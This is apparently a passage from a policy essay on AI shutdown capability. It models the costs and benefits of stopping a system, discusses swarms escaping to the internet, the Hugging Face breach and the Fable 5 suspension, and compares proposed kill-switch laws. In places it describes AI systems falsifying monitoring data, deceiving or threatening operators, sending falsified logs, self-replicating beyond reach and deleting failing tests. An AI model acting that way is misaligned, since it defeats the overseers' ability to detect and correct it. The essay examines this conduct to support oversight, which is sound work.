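where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, the result is 0.252, or about 25%. Nobody has seen enough incidents to estimate these values from data. Even a chance of 0.9 at every step would give only 66%.

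| Step | Illustrative chance | Overall chance if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the danger | 0.8 | 32% |
| Decide to stop | 0.7 | 36% |
| Execute the stop | 0.9 | 28% |
| Contain the harm | 0.5 | 50% |

On these numbers, a developer would gain most from keeping its systems where a shutdown can reach them, for example by guarding the weights, and least from making the switch perfectly reliable.

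The four steps may also fail together. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capable system could falsify the monitoring data, deceive or threaten the people who would order a stop, and tamper with the computers that carry it out. Suppose half of all accidents involve a system that resists in this way. The next table uses invented values that average out to the ones above.

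| Kind of accident | Detect | Decide | Execute | Contain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system does not resist | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 73% |
| The system resists | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 3% |

Across both kinds, a stop works 38% of the time, which is better than 25%. But nearly all the successes come from accidents in which the system does not resist, so we can learn little from the average about the cases people fear most.

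### What the capability is worth

The yearly value of a shutdown capability is roughly

*p* × (*s* − *s*₀) × *L* − *U* − *m* × *M*

where *p* is the chance of a severe accident in a year, *L* is the loss it would cause, *s* is the chance that a prepared stop works and *s*₀ is the chance that an improvised one works. *U* is the cost of upkeep, *m* is the number of mistaken shutdowns a year and *M* is the cost of each.

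People without a plan would still try something, so only the improvement over an improvised stop counts as a benefit. Suppose they detect the danger as often but have lower chances of success at every later step: 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. An improvised stop then works about 5% of the time, and preparation adds 20.4 percentage points. If *p* is 2% and *L* is $100 billion, the expected loss averted is 0.02 × 0.204 × $100 billion, or $408 million a year. If upkeep costs $50 million a year and a mistaken shutdown costing $200 million happens every other year, the net value is $258 million a year.

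All of these numbers are illustrative. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Quantity | Starting value | Less favourable value, and net result | More favourable value, and net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from an accident | $100 billion | $10 billion: −$109 million | $1 trillion: +$3.9 billion |
| Yearly chance of an accident | 2% | 0.2%: −$109 million | 5%: +$870 million |
| Improvement from preparing | 20.4 points | 5 points: −$50 million | 45 points: +$750 million |
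| Cost of a mistaken shutdown | $200 million | $2 billion: −$642 million | $20 million: +$348 million |
| Upkeep | $50 million | $150 million: +$158 million | $20 million: +$288 million |

The size of the loss matters most and is one of the hardest numbers to estimate. The cost of upkeep hardly matters. Of the factors designers can influence, the cost of a mistaken shutdown could do the most to turn a good investment into a bad one, so the ability to stop one agent without stopping everyone's agents is worth a lot.

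Making *L* enormous to account for human extinction, which would outweigh any cost of upkeep, does not settle the question, because the worst accidents are probably also the hardest to stop. Suppose that accidents cost $20 billion when the system does not resist and $180 billion when it does, so that the average is still $100 billion. At the success rates of 73% and 3%, a prepared stop averts an average of $9.8 billion per accident, or $196 million a year. Upkeep and mistaken shutdowns reduce that to $46 million, and subtracting what an improvised stop would have saved could eliminate the rest. Three-quarters of the saving comes from the smaller accidents, so supporters have a stronger case when they cite an agent loose in a hospital network than when they cite extinction.

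### The closing window

Some supporters argue that it will soon be too late to build a working switch. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made this argument in an NBC interview quoted by Zee News. He said that a kill switch would probably work on many AI systems for now, though it would take "quite a lot of switches". Stopping a system was "definitely doable while it's constrained to one sort of physical location", he said, but very soon a switch might fail because a swarm of agents had already spread across the internet by hacking. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* describes a report that a communications firm helped arrange his media appearances, but that does not affect whether his argument is correct.

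Coxon was drawing on Amodei, who had written that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027) a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He presented this as a worry about what could happen, and it would require a swarm much more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face and about as misaligned. If developers fix the misalignment, greater capability alone does not produce his scenario.

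If the two men are right, a shutdown capability is worth more the sooner it is ready. Suppose the chance of containing an accident falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.1 over a year and then stays there, with the other invented values unchanged. A capability ready after three months would avert about $290 million in expected losses over two years, compared with about $101 million for one that takes the full year. This is a strong reason to start with something simple, such as a register of running jobs, and improve it later.

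The same reasoning implies that the capability will become less useful over time. By the end of the year in this example, a shutdown works only 5% of the time, however well its operators have rehearsed. Anyone who believes the forecast should therefore not rely on the switch as a lasting solution, and should spend part of the money on keeping a shutdown possible for longer, by securing model weights and patching the machines that a swarm would hijack.

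The ability to stop AI systems probably won't disappear for all of them at once, though. Each new model starts out in its developer's data centre, where it can be stopped, even if an older one has already escaped. Most customers who misuse a model will also still be using it through an account that the company can close. But the chance of recalling a system will be lost once it has spread.

### Whether a swarm could take over the internet

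Most specialists whom journalists asked about Amodei's forecast thought a takeover of the whole internet was unlikely. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University explained that the internet connects billions of devices through millions of routers from different manufacturers, so an attacker has no single operating system to compromise or central switch to flip. That variety protects the internet from a swarm, but it would also make a widespread swarm harder to remove.

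Many critics pointed to computing power as a constraint. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that the smartest current models need massive data centres just to run, and that very few places could host them. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because its simple software runs on other people's devices. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that an AI swarm would also need a model and the chips to run it, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who use an open-weight model have to pay for computing.

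In October Anthropic published experiments that addressed this objection. It found that models with 30 billion parameters (weights) or fewer could already do many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Such models could run on the combined processing power of cheap hijacked devices. According to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Anthropic said that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they could replicate on their own by the end of 2026, and that such a system would have no central point to shut off.

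Outside reactions were mixed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration". In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, said he would have expected to start worrying around summer 2027. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms for more than 20 years, expects self-replicating models to appear but noted that Anthropic had used a simulated network with a trivial security flaw. He thought a real AI botnet would put a small coordination program on most machines, rather than a full copy of the model. Investigators might then be able to disable it by finding the machines that run the model, which would be easier than cleaning every infected device.

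The two warnings from Anthropic describe different threats. The models that are best at hacking need large data centres, which people can find and disconnect, while the models that could hide on televisions and routers are much less capable. Amodei's forecast requires one system that is good at hacking and can also hide on small devices, and nobody has shown such a system yet. But small models are improving, and a swarm of them that broke into a data centre could run a larger model there.

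A swarm could do great harm without taking over the internet. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Even before modern AI, in 2016, criminals used a botnet called Mirai, built from hijacked cameras and routers, to attack Sony's PlayStation Network and a company that directs internet traffic. Disrupting that company cut off Amazon, PayPal and Twitter for many users in the United States and Europe.

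Previous warnings about hacking are a reason for some scepticism. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that the consequences could be severe if Mythos-level hacking skills spread. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists had reacted much more calmly than governments. But a month is a short time in which to test such a warning, and the Hugging Face breach came two months after that article.

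Amodei's forecast for the whole internet is weakly supported, but the closing-window argument requires only that some systems become able to run on machines their developers cannot reach. The experts Engadget interviewed broadly agreed that this could happen in the near future.

Some defences, though slower than a switch, would still raise the chance of containing a system once a switch can no longer stop it. Anthropic suggests that internet providers notify customers whose devices are infected and limit them to a short list of safe websites, which worked well against Mirai. It also points to Britain's ban on easily guessed default passwords.

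### Known buildings and unwilling owners

Critics object that AI systems run in many data centres at once. Colgan and colleagues use an imagined case to show that even finding the right building would not solve the problem. A developer licenses a model to a medium-sized firm, which adapts it for cyber work and runs it on rented computers. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The developer has no control over the adapted agent.

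Their study of electricity found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to such a system quickly. In two recent cases, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Coxon's condition that a system sits in one physical location is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an easy stop.

Much of this gap is a failure to prepare, which supports the case for the capability. A developer could make licensees run its models behind a permission check like the one in OpenAI's Control Room, and data-centre operators could agree in advance whose orders to follow. Neither measure would help with an open-weight model. Sabin reports that attackers blocked by Claude's safeguards switched to such models in a number of cases.

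### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The best evidence about the downsides of a shutdown comes from June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. The US government issued its order barring foreign nationals three days later, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone.

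The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

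If that is right, the suspension did little to keep the technique's results from attackers, because Anthropic moved users to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could reproduce them. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have had other reasons. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* cites reports that earlier restrictions on Mythos were partly due to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to it.

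The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order. That is slow compared with Control Room's 35 seconds, given that a cooperative company controlled the servers. Anthropic may have spent much of the time getting legal advice and warning customers, and one user's log cannot show when everyone else lost access. A businessman quoted by Business Standard said the government had revoked the technology "inside ninety minutes", which does not fit Willison's log unless he started counting later.

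AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error and new ones opened on another Claude model. Software that businesses had built to call Fable 5 directly stopped getting answers. Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026) reports that about 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the decision, arguing that it deprived defenders of a tool while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model, GLM-5.2.

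The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days by including the day the model came back. Customers who reached the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

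No public estimate of the total cost seems to exist. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), Anthropic said the model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million people each lost $1 worth of time, the cost would be the $200 million assumed above for a mistaken shutdown. The real figure could be much lower, since people had only three days to start relying on Fable 5 and had a good substitute.

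The episode supports both sides. It shows that a company can withdraw a frontier model worldwide in an evening without a disaster, but also that poor preparation can make a stop broader than anyone intended. With a reliable way to check nationality, Anthropic could have kept serving its American customers.

### Hospitals and firms that depend on a model

A shutdown would do far more damage to a hospital that had used a model for two years to schedule operations and check prescriptions. The nearest comparison is from 2024, when a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Darren Guccione of the software company Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller firms are at greater risk because they are likely to depend on the same few frontier models and have less money to pay for several.

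Firms can reduce the damage by listing the tasks that depend on each model and keeping a fallback for the important ones. A second model from the same developer would have been enough in June, but would be useless if the order covered all of that developer's models. A hospital would do better with a different supplier or a procedure that staff can carry out by hand, and it should practise switching before it has to.

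These preparations are worthwhile even if no government ever orders a shutdown, because models also fail for ordinary reasons. But the objection will grow stronger if firms come to depend more on AI and escaped systems become harder to contain, because a mistaken shutdown would then do more damage and a justified one would achieve less.

### False alarms, accidental and deliberate

Operators will sometimes stop a system that was harmless. Whether they should take that risk depends on the stakes. Stopping is worthwhile when

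*q* × *S* > (1 − *q*) × *M*

where *q* is the chance that the danger is real, *S* is the loss that a justified stop would avert and *M* is the cost of a mistaken one. If *S* is $50 billion and *M* is $200 million, operators should act when they think the danger is just 0.4% likely. If *S* is only $500 million, they should wait until it is about 29% likely.

Operators who always acted at the 0.4% threshold would make about 250 mistaken stops for every justified one. Long before they had made that many, customers would leave and staff would start ignoring the alarms. Narrow stops avoid most of this problem. If pausing one agent costs $10,000, operators can afford to do it on very slight suspicion while they investigate.

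An attacker might also cause a false alarm on purpose or seize the switch itself. The Indian Express reports that people have raised similar fears about kill switches in smartphones. Requiring two people to approve a broad stop would make such attacks harder but would also slow down a justified stop. Designers face the same trade-off when deciding what a system should do if its switch breaks. Control Room's automatic halt is sensible for research, but it lets an attacker who disables Control Room stop OpenAI's experiments. A hospital system should probably fall back to limited operation instead.

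A rival or a hostile state could trigger a stop without access to the switch by producing misleading evidence. In June, a report about a narrow flaw was enough to remove a model for 18 days, though nothing published suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith. A state preparing a cyberattack would have a particular reason to do so, since the stop would deprive defenders of a tool. Officials can guard against this by checking whether other models can do the same thing before ordering a broad stop.

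### False reassurance

A switch may make people careless, much as OpenAI relied too heavily on its sandbox in July.

In the invented figures, a stop fails 95.2% of the time without preparation and 74.8% of the time with it. If having a switch made a company careless enough to have 0.952 / 0.748 = 1.27 times as many accidents, society would be no safer, even before counting the cost of upkeep. If containment were certain, accidents could nearly double before the benefit disappeared. Feeling safe because of a switch is therefore most dangerous when the switch is weak, since a smaller increase in accidents cancels its benefit.

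In the example of the system with a 12% chance of causing damage, the switch made it worth running, for a gain of $28 million. But people outside the company now face $60 million in expected damage that they would have avoided if the system had stayed off. If they get few of the benefits, they have good reason to object.

Supporters can answer that companies should publish how often the switch fails. A company that ran regular drills and let outsiders see the results would find it harder to deceive itself. Guccione makes the related point that verifiable controls would let customers rely less on vendors' claims. A legal requirement that companies could satisfy with paperwork would have the opposite effect.

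### Reluctance to use it

A company may have a working switch and still hesitate to use it. It loses revenue as soon as it stops a model, while most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Suppose a pause would cost a company $100 million and prevent $300 million in expected harm, a fifth of which the company would have had to pay for. The pause is good for society, but the company saves only $60 million, so it loses $40 million overall. Colgan and colleagues list commercial and legal worries among the reasons a developer might refuse to act.

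Despite this arithmetic, Coxon told NBC that laboratories should regulate themselves, because he believes their leaders sincerely want to slow down. OpenAI stopped its tests in July once it understood what was happening, and it paused some training in August. But those decisions mostly affected research. Withdrawing a product that earns billions of dollars would be harder, and a rival could pick up the customers the same day.

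Companies can make the decision easier by setting the conditions for a stop in advance and giving the authority to order one to staff whose pay does not depend on sales. They can also start with a narrow stop, which costs them little. The Fable 5 case suggests that the law can overcome a company's reluctance altogether, since Anthropic obeyed the order within hours despite thinking it mistaken. But the officials who gave the order may have misjudged the danger, and Anthropic, which knew the model best, could not overrule them.

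## Who should be able to order a shutdown

The people who may order an AI system to be shut down are often not the people who can do it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department claimed the authority to cut off Claude Fable 5, but only Anthropic could do it. An order is also useless if nobody can carry it out. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its operators out. Ordering that company to shut the system down would not help, because its operators were already trying to.

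A law can directly authorize an official to order a shutdown, but it can create the ability to shut a system down only by requiring companies to build it. Voters may support one of these measures without the other. Congressman Ted Lieu cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to keep a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that doesn't show that as many want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

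In Oren Perez's study of AI incidents, the missing element was usually legal, which suggests that people lack the authority to stop an incident more often than the ability. On his figures, filling every legal gap would have raised the share of incidents that somebody could stop from 20% to 84%. That is an upper limit, because a legal power helps only if someone notices the problem in time. OpenAI needed no new law to stop its own agents in July and still took nine days. Classifying the gaps also takes judgement. If a company could have closed an account but had no duty to, one researcher might call that a legal gap and another might call it a bad decision by the company.

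### An export law used as a kill switch

The Commerce Department did not publish the legal basis for its June order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order most likely relied on export regulations. These treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Officials can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. They had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

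The regulations probably do not stretch that far. When someone uses Fable 5 over the internet, the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, and export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software remotely. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to such use. One possible argument for the order is that foreign users could *distil* the model, or train another model on its answers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues in reply that ordinary software does not become a controlled release just because laborious extraction is possible, so it is hard to see why a model should be different.

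Using export rules also made the stop broader. Those rules distinguish Americans from foreigners, so the order did too, although an American criminal was a greater danger than a French hospital's security team. A law written for AI could have let officials restrict only the hacking technique that worried them.

Without published criteria, even a justified shutdown order can look like a punishment. Many people suspected a political motive for the order against Anthropic. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar skills. But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the order came after Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted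 by thezvi in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complained that there were no rules for how anyone could turn such a model off.

Frazier and his co-author, Lisa Klaassen, asked who would give a shutdown order, when, and what it would cover. Three proposals from 2026 give different answers to these questions.

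### The proposals compared

Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, deals only with shutdowns. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is broader, covering testing and transparency as well as emergency orders. In November a California state agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report written with outside experts. The table's information on the two bills comes from their texts, and its information on California comes from CalMatters and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

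| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | companies that offer others a system costing over $100 million in computing to develop, and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations | large developers of advanced models |
| What triggers an order | an incident that has already occurred | a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing human control |
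| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | state officials, if the company refuses to act |
| Review | the Secretary reconsiders within five days of a petition; a federal appeals court can review | a hearing, then a federal court once the order is final | a court, with the order in force until it rules otherwise |
| Highest penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations | for the legislature to set |
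| Status at the start of December 2026 | in a House committee | in two House committees | not binding; legislators return on 7 December |

The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, 2026). Support for the Kill Switch Act is more one-sided. Nine of the ten House members who joined it between its introduction and 5 October were Democrats (PolicyRisk, 2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair in November, so he will help set the agenda when they take control in January.

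### When officials could act

Under the Kill Switch Act, an order can follow any of four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down,
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage,
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

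This definition of loss of control is much looser than the International AI Safety Report's, because it doesn't require that control be difficult to regain. A customer's coding agent that deleted a failing test would arguably meet it. But Homeland Security would struggle to justify shutting down a whole model over a deleted test, because the bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident.

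Under the bill, the Secretary cannot use the emergency power until an incident has occurred, however clear the warning signs are. The department must consider requiring companies to have the ability to throttle or suspend a system when there is a credible risk, but it could not order them to use that ability on the basis of such a risk alone.

The FRONTIER Act allows earlier action and sets out a longer procedure.

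1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary decision and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule on the request within 30 days.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
4. To continue the stop, the Secretary must publish written reasons and issue a final order. This lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
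5. The developer can then ask a federal court in Washington to set the order aside.

Until the order is final, courts can hear only constitutional challenges. A company that asked for a hearing on the first day might wait 30 days for a ruling. An order like June's, which lasted 18 days, could therefore end before courts can hear any other kind of challenge. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could apparently go to court the same day, but the order would have no expiry date.

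### Two test cases

In announcing his bill, Lieu claimed that it addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the Fable 5 suspension. The bill's text makes both claims doubtful.

The breach raises three questions under the bill. The first is whether OpenAI meets the revenue test, which counts income from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, every new model would be exempt until the following January, however much it earned. But officials would probably count all of a company's qualifying systems together, and the bill lets the department update the definitions of who is covered.

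It is harder to say whether the models themselves are covered, because covered systems are those a company offers to others. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model that also took part.

The main difficulty is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation". The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI's environment stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet. The agents also did the damage on the servers of a company that had not agreed to any test. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and the agents were still working on the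 test OpenAI had given them. The bill's wording supports OpenAI's interpretation better, even though the government's fits the bill's purpose. Congress could settle the matter by limiting the exclusion to incidents whose effects stay inside the test.

Even if the bill had applied, an order would have come too late to stop the attack. It ended on 13 July, and nobody knew until 20 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible. With 15 days to report, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August, but California's proposed 48-hour limit would have required a report by 22 July. Officials could then have asked whether every version of the research model was off, a week before OpenAI found the version it had missed.

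The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem with testing because it covers a developer's internal use of a model, but its threshold for harm is far higher. The agents opened five datasets, so Commerce would have had to argue that they were about to do something much worse. The agents' administrator-level access supports that argument somewhat, but probably not enough to establish an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

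The June order fits neither bill well. A report that researchers have found a way around a model's safeguards is not an incident under the Kill Switch Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have had to explain how Fable 5 created an imminent catastrophic risk if weaker models could find the same flaws. That bill also bars any federal official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

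### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047. Before training a model above certain computing or spending limits, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down the entire model promptly, according to a discussion published by Lawfare. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 the legislature took up a milder bill, SB 53. An early version would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but not to have that ability, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

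Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that alarm over rogue AI led the governor to revive parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a shutdown switch. Under the resulting report, officials could also order its use, but they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency services office would investigate afterwards. The least-restrictive rule would have been useful in June, when a filter might have been enough instead of a worldwide withdrawal.

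CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". The federal FRONTIER Act could block part of the plan. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which would threaten the 48-hour deadline. The Act does not list shutdown orders, so California could argue that it may still issue them.

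The bill's supporters want uniform standards instead of 50 sets of state rules. In November Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but had not published the text by the end of the month. Lieu accepts federal rules that override weaker state ones, but Broadband Breakfast reports that he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

### Who should decide

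Developers can act fastest, because they run the systems and need nobody's permission, and they know most about how a model behaves. But they have a financial reason to hesitate. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting the consumer model ahead of safety. Anthropic may be right that the flaw was minor, but an outsider had no easy way to tell. California's plan makes sense because it gives the company the first chance to act, and the state steps in only if the company refuses.

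A regulator has no sales to protect and can see problems at several companies at once. But it may know much less about the system than its developer does, and officials have their own reasons to act or delay. Both federal bills give the decision to a member of the president's cabinet, whom the president can dismiss. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must consult a new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. The Secretary also appoints the under secretary, which makes the under secretary a weak check on the Secretary's decision.

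Courts are more independent, but judges have little technical knowledge and usually wait for both sides to present evidence. The case for acting before a court rules is strong when harm is growing quickly. Suppose a real danger does $1 billion of damage a day, a mistaken stop costs $10 million a day, and a judge needs one day to decide. If *q* is the chance that the danger is real, waiting costs *q* × $1 billion on average, and stopping first costs (1 − *q*) × $10 million. Stopping first is cheaper whenever *q* is above about 1%.

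This supports California's proposal to keep an order in force while a court considers it, but not keeping an ordinary challenge out of court for a month, as the FRONTIER Act could. The reason for acting before a judge rules is the time the ruling would take, and that reason no longer applies once the judge has had a day to decide.

Independent verifiers, who test models and safety procedures, could supply the expertise that judges and cabinet members lack. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Amodei calling for mandatory third-party tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wants the government's power to block a model to be based on these tests.

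None of the three proposals would let verifiers order a shutdown themselves. Verifiers have conflicts of interest too, since they need the companies' cooperation and often their money. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. California's panel suggests that the state consider choosing the auditor for each company. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent of the industry, but would also protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection encourages people to take on the work, but also gives verifiers less reason to avoid careless approvals.

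These groups could share the decision. A developer's staff could stop an agent immediately, and if they refused, an official could order a narrow stop for a few days. A verifier would then test the model, and a court would decide whether the stop should continue. In June, a verifier could have checked within days whether other models could do what alarmed the government. If Anthropic's tests were right, the case for a long suspension would have failed well before the 18th day.

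With this many people involved, each might wait for another to act during a fast attack. The law would have to make clear that a developer may stop a system without anyone's permission, and that an official need not wait for a verifier when the danger is urgent.

### Political abuse and free speech

A president could use a shutdown power to punish a disloyal company or favour its rival. Only days before the June order, Amodei had called for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". An official might not have to issue an order. If a department can fine a company $20 million a day, the company has reason to comply when that department asks it to change how its chatbot discusses an election.

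Another, less obvious weakness of the Kill Switch Act is that it gives a right of appeal to the company but not to users who lose access. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service, and the Secretary could order such a suspension after an incident. The proportionality rule should prevent officials from using an accident at a power station to cut off an unrelated journalist, but if they did it anyway, the journalist would have no right of appeal under the bill. Neither would a hospital that lost a model it relied on.

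Publicity is a partial safeguard. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress and, where practicable, notice to users. The FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring the Secretary to publish final orders, though officials may remove trade secrets and security information. Provisional orders go to Congress within three days but need not be public, so one that lasts only a short time could remain largely secret.

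An automatic end date makes abuse harder because officials have to justify renewing the order. Requiring them to treat similar models alike would also help. The suspicion in June arose largely because the government singled out one company it was already fighting.

*Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines three grounds for legal challenges to American restrictions on AI: the First Amendment's protection of free speech, the limits on agencies' authority, and the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires states to follow fair procedures. The free-speech problem depends on what an order forbids. American courts have treated some computer code as speech, so a ban on publishing weights or research would be easier to challenge in court than an order to stop an agent from sending commands to a hospital. Chatbots are a harder case because millions of people use them to read, write and argue. Stopping a model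 for everyone because of one dangerous ability would also block much lawful expression. A narrow order therefore has legal as well as practical advantages.

Fair procedure favours short orders for a similar reason. In a real emergency, a government can often act first and hold a hearing afterwards, but delaying the hearing becomes harder to defend as the weeks pass.

### Models that run abroad

A national order works best on a company with offices and money in the country that issues it. The United States can therefore stop many of the leading models everywhere, including for people who have no say in its decisions. The think tank CEPA writes that the June order gave users no warning or transition period and angered Europeans. A European company had no right to petition the Commerce Department, even if it relied on Fable 5 as much as an American company did.

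Other governments have less power over American models. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern the European market, so a model withdrawn there could keep running in the United States. The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch. If it had one, an American developer could comply by cutting off British customers and keep the model running for everyone else.

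Suppose an AI agent running on rented servers in Germany attacks hospitals in India for a customer in Brazil, using a model from an American company. If the model runs on the company's own service, the American government can order the company to cut the agent off. If the model is open-weight, its developer cannot switch it off, but German authorities could still act against the data centre. India can block some of the traffic and ask the other countries for help. In the open-weight case, the country where the computers are has the most important authority, but it may be the last to learn of the attack.

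The blogger adakonig argues in *The Wrong Lever* that an off switch "grips only what obeys", so restricting commercial models pushes users towards open ones that no government can recall. This is a real drawback of broad orders, and frequent shutdowns would repeat it. The objection is weaker against rare, narrow orders, since customers have little reason to change models because a company stopped somebody else's agent.

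Governments could reduce the gap by agreeing in advance whom to contact in each country, what evidence to send and how quickly to respond. Such an agreement would help in more ordinary cases like the Hugging Face breach, where the victim did not know whom to call, but not if a government wanted the attack to continue.

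## Slowing development compared with being able to stop it

A shutdown order can remove a dangerous system, but it doesn't slow progress, so the developer can train a more capable system the following month. Slowing development, in turn, can't recall a system that is already out of control.

| Situation | What a switch does | What pacing does |
|---|---|---|
| An agent attacks another company from its developer's own data centre | ends the attack, if someone notices in time | makes such agents appear later, perhaps with better training |
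| A customer uses a hosted model to write ransomware | closes the account | almost nothing |
| Models will soon defeat safeguards that hospitals need 18 months to replace | almost nothing | gives the hospitals time |
| New models arrive faster than anyone can test them | stops those that visibly misbehave | gives testers time |
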